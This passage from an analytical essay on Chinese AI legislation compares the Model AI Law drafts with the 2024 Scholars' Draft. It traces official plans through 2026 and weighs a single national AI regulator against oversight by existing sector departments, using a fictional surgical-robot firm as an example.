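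Other additions would involve more agencies. Version 2.0 offers tax credits for spending on AI safety, which the tax authorities would have to administer. It also encourages the state to buy open-source AI that meets national standards and proposes new copyright exceptions for training data. Zhou Hui suggested reducing developers' personal information duties while they build foundation models, which would loosen a law that the CAC coordinates. This would reduce some of the double compliance that worried Dorwart, but only if the CAC accepted the AI law's more lenient terms.

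The new version also adds special duties for state bodies that provide or use AI. A ministry could then be both a fellow regulator and a regulated user. This makes the authority's rank more important, because it would have to supervise departments whose cooperation it needed.

### Version 3.0

Zhou and colleagues issued version 3.0 on 28 June 2025. Their published description calls for "technically capable supervisory bodies" and for ethics review throughout the life of an AI system. The description does not name the authority or explain how it would work with the CAC.

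The plural "bodies" probably doesn't mean that the drafters had given up on a single regulator. The description of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* also refers to "regulatory bodies", although Zhou Hui's account of that version has one competent authority. In 2026 The Legal 500 still listed a dedicated AI regulator among the Model AI Law's proposals, without specifying the version.

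Some of the other additions could change how the authority worked. Whistleblower protection would help a regulator that had weak investigative powers in version 1.0, because employees could report what inspectors had no clear right to look for. Third-party evaluation, which the drafters include among their measures to support small and medium-sized companies, could save those companies money if several agencies accepted the same result, but the description does not mention a duty to do so.

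The most interesting addition for relations between agencies is a "policy adaptability assessment", which would test whether new and existing legal instruments still suited the technology and its risks. The description doesn't specify who would carry out the assessments or whether anyone would have to act on the results. If the national AI authority carried them out, it could press the CAC or a ministry to change a rule that was out of date or duplicated another, which comes close to the limits on existing agencies that Shi had asked for. An agency assessing its own rules would have little reason to find them unnecessary.

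## Whether to centralize AI oversight: the debate from 2024 to December 2026

In the spring of 2024, the journal that published the roundtable by 杨 and colleagues described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view in China. Its editors added that scholars still disagreed widely about the law's aims, structure and rules. The two drafts then in circulation differed sharply on who should enforce the law.

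### Many departments and a coordinator

The rival to the Model AI Law is the Scholars' Draft (人工智能法（学者建议稿）), which seven specialists from seven institutions released on 16 March 2024. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law is listed first among the drafters, who also include Cheng Ying and Han Xuzhi. The English version is Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

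Article 59 does not put any one department in the lead. It makes "the relevant departments" of the State Council responsible for AI within their existing areas, adds local government departments down to the county level, and calls all of them the "main oversight departments for AI". This term covers a very large number of offices, although in English it looks like the name of one agency, especially where the translation uses the singular.

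Article 58 adds an "overall planning and coordination mechanism" to guide the state's work on AI. Together with the departments, it would prepare national strategies and write detailed rules on matters such as ethics reviews, data labelling and licence registration. The article doesn't specify who would sit on it or whether it could overrule a ministry. It also gives the mechanism no power to investigate companies. Article 60 leaves that power to the departments in each industry. If two departments opened cases over the same chatbot, the mechanism could mediate, but neither department would clearly have to defer to the other.

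The draft also drops the general permit. Under Article 49 a company needs a licence only where another law or regulation already demands one. In place of the Model AI Law's negative list, the drafters put heavier duties on "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use (the article gives no figures);
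- anything else that laws and regulations add.

Under these rules, Lanting, the fictional maker of surgical-robot software, could begin development without a permit. Before offering the software, it would assess the risks itself or hire someone to do it, and keep the report for at least three years. Once the authorities notified Lanting that its software was critical AI, it would have seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. The department in charge would then have thirty working days to record the filing or ask for more material.

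From then on Lanting would need a security management unit, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and at least one risk assessment a year. Officials could test the product at random. Lanting would still need any approval that medical device law required.

The weakness is that a company need not register until it receives the notice. Article 62 makes "the State" responsible for identifying critical AI but doesn't name a department, so a risky product could be on sale for months before anyone classified it. But a wrong classification would also harm companies less than under the Model AI Law, because the developer could keep working.

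In the roundtable, Zhang Linghan defended the category as a way to reduce the burden on ordinary developers. Zhang also wanted the law to exempt scientific research and free open-source AI; version 1.0 of the Model AI Law exempted neither. The two drafts are closer on how to classify AI. Article 61 of the other draft grades it by importance and potential harm, much as the Model AI Law does for the negative list. Officials would have similar discretion under both drafts, but the consequences would be milder than under the Model AI Law.

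The Scholars' Draft provides stronger inspection powers than Version 1.0. Article 65 lets the departments question people, copy records and inspect premises. They can also seize equipment if the head of the department approves. Version 1.0 gave its national AI authority none of these powers explicitly. Under Article 64 of the Scholars' Draft, the state would also promote mutual recognition of safety assessments. This could spare companies some of the duplicate work Cheng described, although promoting recognition is weaker than requiring agencies to accept each other's results.

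### Room for reform, or a new body at the centre

Cheng Ying took a cautious line on institutions in the same roundtable, in May 2024. Cheng argued that the law should leave room for later reform of the coordinating bodies and for new ways of coordinating regulators. Other governments were still rearranging theirs:

- The EU had set up an AI Office to oversee the AI Act, its general law on AI, with a panel of independent scientists to advise on it.
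- Spain had created Europe's first AI regulator.
- The United States had planned a White House council to coordinate the federal agencies.
- A British white paper had argued for stronger central coordination because general-purpose models touch too many fields to fit any one regulator's remit.

Only Spain offers a clear example of a separate national regulator. The American and British plans worked through existing agencies, and the EU also divides oversight. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, a comparison of the EU and China, explain that each member state must designate its own authorities to supervise compliance, while a European board coordinates them. If the British case is the best guide for China, it supports coordinating existing agencies. Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, do group Britain and China together as "partner-style" regulators, in contrast to a "paternalistic"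 EU.

Cheng's examples therefore support leaving the question open more than they support a single authority. But a law that leaves it open could pass without removing any of the existing overlaps.

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, listed the lack of a clear regulator among five main problems in Chinese AI legislation. In their account, agencies write repetitive rules to extend their own powers, then pass one another complicated cases that cross several fields. They accepted that specialized departments know their industries. They also pointed out that regulators of any kind know less about technical risks than the companies that build the systems, a problem that merging agencies wouldn't solve.

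Xu and Zhang's remedy is a new national AI authority that coordinates the others and gives general guidance, while the departments for each industry write the detailed rules. Companies would test products in regulatory sandboxes and report the results, and industry associations would help with standards. Although Xu and Zhang want central and local bodies to share the work, they still support a central regulator, with a narrower job than the licensing authority of version 1.0.

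Xu and Zhang borrow the two levels from the EU, but the comparison is strained. They place industry-specific duties under local government, although national agencies such as the medical products regulator already oversee important uses of AI. They don't explain whether the new authority could give those agencies orders.

### What the government has decided

Official plans for an AI law moved slowly. In June 2023 the State Council listed one among the bills it was preparing to submit, but Xu and Zhang noted that the legislature's five-year plan that September did not mention it. The State Council listed the law again in May 2024, still only as a bill in preparation. That July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision, which the government could build with or without a general law. According to reports in April 2025, Zhou Guangquan of the national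 legislature saw no urgency for a comprehensive law.

The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a regulator or move powers between agencies.

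Two plans published on 11 May 2026 went further. *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), a set of interviews in the state newspaper *Legal Daily*, quotes both. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also planned laws on shared resources, such as data and computing power, and on important uses of AI. The legislature's Standing Committee asked "relevant parties" (有关方面) to continue research and drafting, and said it would schedule deliberation as circumstances allowed.

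In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that research on AI legislation would accelerate that year. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law while balancing development and safety, according to 证券时报's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-tech department, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also mentioned safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

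None of these statements names the drafter. The NDRC is a plausible candidate because it has repeatedly discussed the law, and so is the Ministry of Justice, which handles legislation for the State Council. But an agency can announce a bill without writing it, and "relevant parties" could include both of them and the CAC. The statements also do not name a regulator or mention a new agency. "Comprehensive" describes the law's scope, and a broad law could still divide enforcement among a dozen departments.

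Who drafts the bill could matter a good deal for the choice, because a ministry that writes it can protect its own powers. A regulator closely tied to industrial policy might be more likely if the NDRC drafted the bill than if the CAC did. This is speculation, and no public text yet supports it.

### Sector rules first

The argument over timing continued after the plans of May 2026. In the *Legal Daily* interviews that July, Zhi Zhenfeng defended China's practice of making rules for particular fields first and a unified law once conditions were ripe. Zhi and Zhou Hui both work at the CASS Institute of Law, so the institute's scholars do not all agree on the matter.

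Zhi's reasons are mostly practical. Short, quick rules have dealt with specific problems such as recommendation algorithms and the misuse of facial recognition. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that a general law could amount to empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments would give legislators something to work from. Zhi also regards the new provisions in the Cybersecurity Law as a solid legal basis for keeping AI reliable and under control.

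Zhi thinks a unified law should wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work. These conditions are sensible, but AI changes fast enough that someone could always claim they weren't met. Zhi also wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years. This would probably strengthen the CAC, which runs the filing system, and make a later transfer to a national AI authority harder.

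*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article in the prosecutors' newspaper *Procuratorate Daily*, similarly reports a preliminary consensus among scholars that China could not expect to pass an all-embracing AI law in a single step. But it also criticizes the tradition of each department legislating for its own area, because AI's risks cross departmental boundaries and this approach leaves gaps between departments' rules.

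Several of the experts interviewed mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology: a technology is easy to control early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, but hard to control by the time the risks are clear. The same could be true of regulators, since an agency with a small registry is easier to merge than one with thousands of entries, trained staff and companies used to its forms.

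Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, took a different approach in the *Legal Daily* interviews. Dai wanted the law to concentrate on an overall framework, including clear rules on who decides each kind of question and by what procedure, but did not propose a particular agency. The suggestion is still more useful than a general call for coordination, because drafters would have to settle conflicts between agencies in the text. They could give every decision to one authority or divide the decisions among ten, as long as the law assigned each one.

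Another academic draft arrived in October 2026, from Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes. Scholars told 财新网 (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026) that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These aims don't show whether the draft favors centralization, because either a single regulator or a rule that agencies accept each other's assessments could reduce duplicate compliance.

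### Two disputes that are easy to confuse

Someone can want a comprehensive law soon and still oppose a single regulator, as the Scholars' Draft shows. Someone can also want to wait for the law without objecting to a single regulator in principle. The main positions look like this:

| Position | Comprehensive law? | Who would regulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law | Yes | A national AI authority |
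| Scholars' Draft | Yes | Existing departments, with a coordination mechanism |
| Cheng Ying | Yes, in broad terms | Left open for later reform |
| Xu and Zhang | Yes, with detailed rules for each field | A coordinating national authority and sector departments |
| Zhi Zhenfeng | Later, after more sector rules | No agency proposed |
| Dai Xin | A framework law | Powers allocated in the law, no agency proposed |
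| State Council plan, May 2026 | Yes, at a faster pace | No agency named |

Zhi's interview is therefore poor evidence against a national AI authority. Xu and Zhang cite Ding Xiaodong as favouring laws for particular fields before a unified one, but that doesn't mean he rejects a single regulator. In 2026, now that the government has endorsed a comprehensive law, it is probably more tempting to make the opposite mistake and treat support for such a law as support for a single regulator. By endorsing the law, the government answered Zhi's doubts about timing, at least politically, but it didn't favour Zhou Hui's regulator over the mechanism in the Scholars' Draft.

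### One authority or several

Zhou Hui argues for one authority mainly on the grounds that it would avoid duplicate regulation. A single body can also interpret the same duty the same way for a bank and a hospital, though much of this consistency could come from the law itself. Article 64 of the Scholars' Draft, for instance, provides for a common assessment framework and common test data. Departments might still apply these differently, and one authority would have an advantage there.

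A single point of contact is easier to achieve without a new agency. The registration platform in the Scholars' Draft would give companies one place to submit documents, although several inspectors might still read them and visit the companies.

The best argument for centralization is that it pools expertise, particularly on foundation models. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so no industry regulator is the obvious one to oversee it. People who can test such a model are presumably scarce, and having eight departments compete for them would be wasteful. The expert committee in Article 68 of the Scholars' Draft could advise those departments, but outside specialists are a weak substitute for permanent staff.

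Sector knowledge matters more for AI inside an ordinary product. Judging a surgical robot, for example, requires people who understand both surgery and software, and a general AI office would have to hire them or consult the medical regulator anyway.

Existing agencies also have powers they can use today. According to 钟, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security found in September 2025 that a company supplying training data for generative models had processed facial and other biometric data without the required privacy assessment. The local police penalized the company and ordered it to correct the problem, without needing an AI law or AI regulator. The case shows that the present system can act, but not how many other cases it misses. It is also a small example of the overlap between agencies, since the CAC coordinates the protection of personal information but the police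 enforced it here.

The cost of reorganization is harder to judge because Xu and Zhang propose a national authority without estimating its staff or budget. During the transition, companies would have to handle both old and new filings. Dai noted that China's tools for governing AI grew out of years of regulating social media, games and online shopping. A hasty transfer could lose some of that experience. If the State Council gave the job to an existing agency, the change would be cheaper, but that agency would bring its own priorities.

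Over-licensing is a fair objection to version 1.0 but a weaker one to centralization itself. The drafters could keep the national AI authority and replace its permits with the registration and annual assessments proposed in the Scholars' Draft. Multiple regulators could also require more permits than a central one if each created its own.

The arguments favor dividing oversight between one expert body for foundation models and the existing regulators for products in their own fields. Xu and Zhang's proposal comes closest to this, but it would need firmer rules for resolving conflicts between regulators. Neither version 1.0 nor the coordination mechanism in Article 58 of the Scholars' Draft settles which regulator would prevail if the medical regulator approved Lanting's robot but the AI authority objected to the model inside it.
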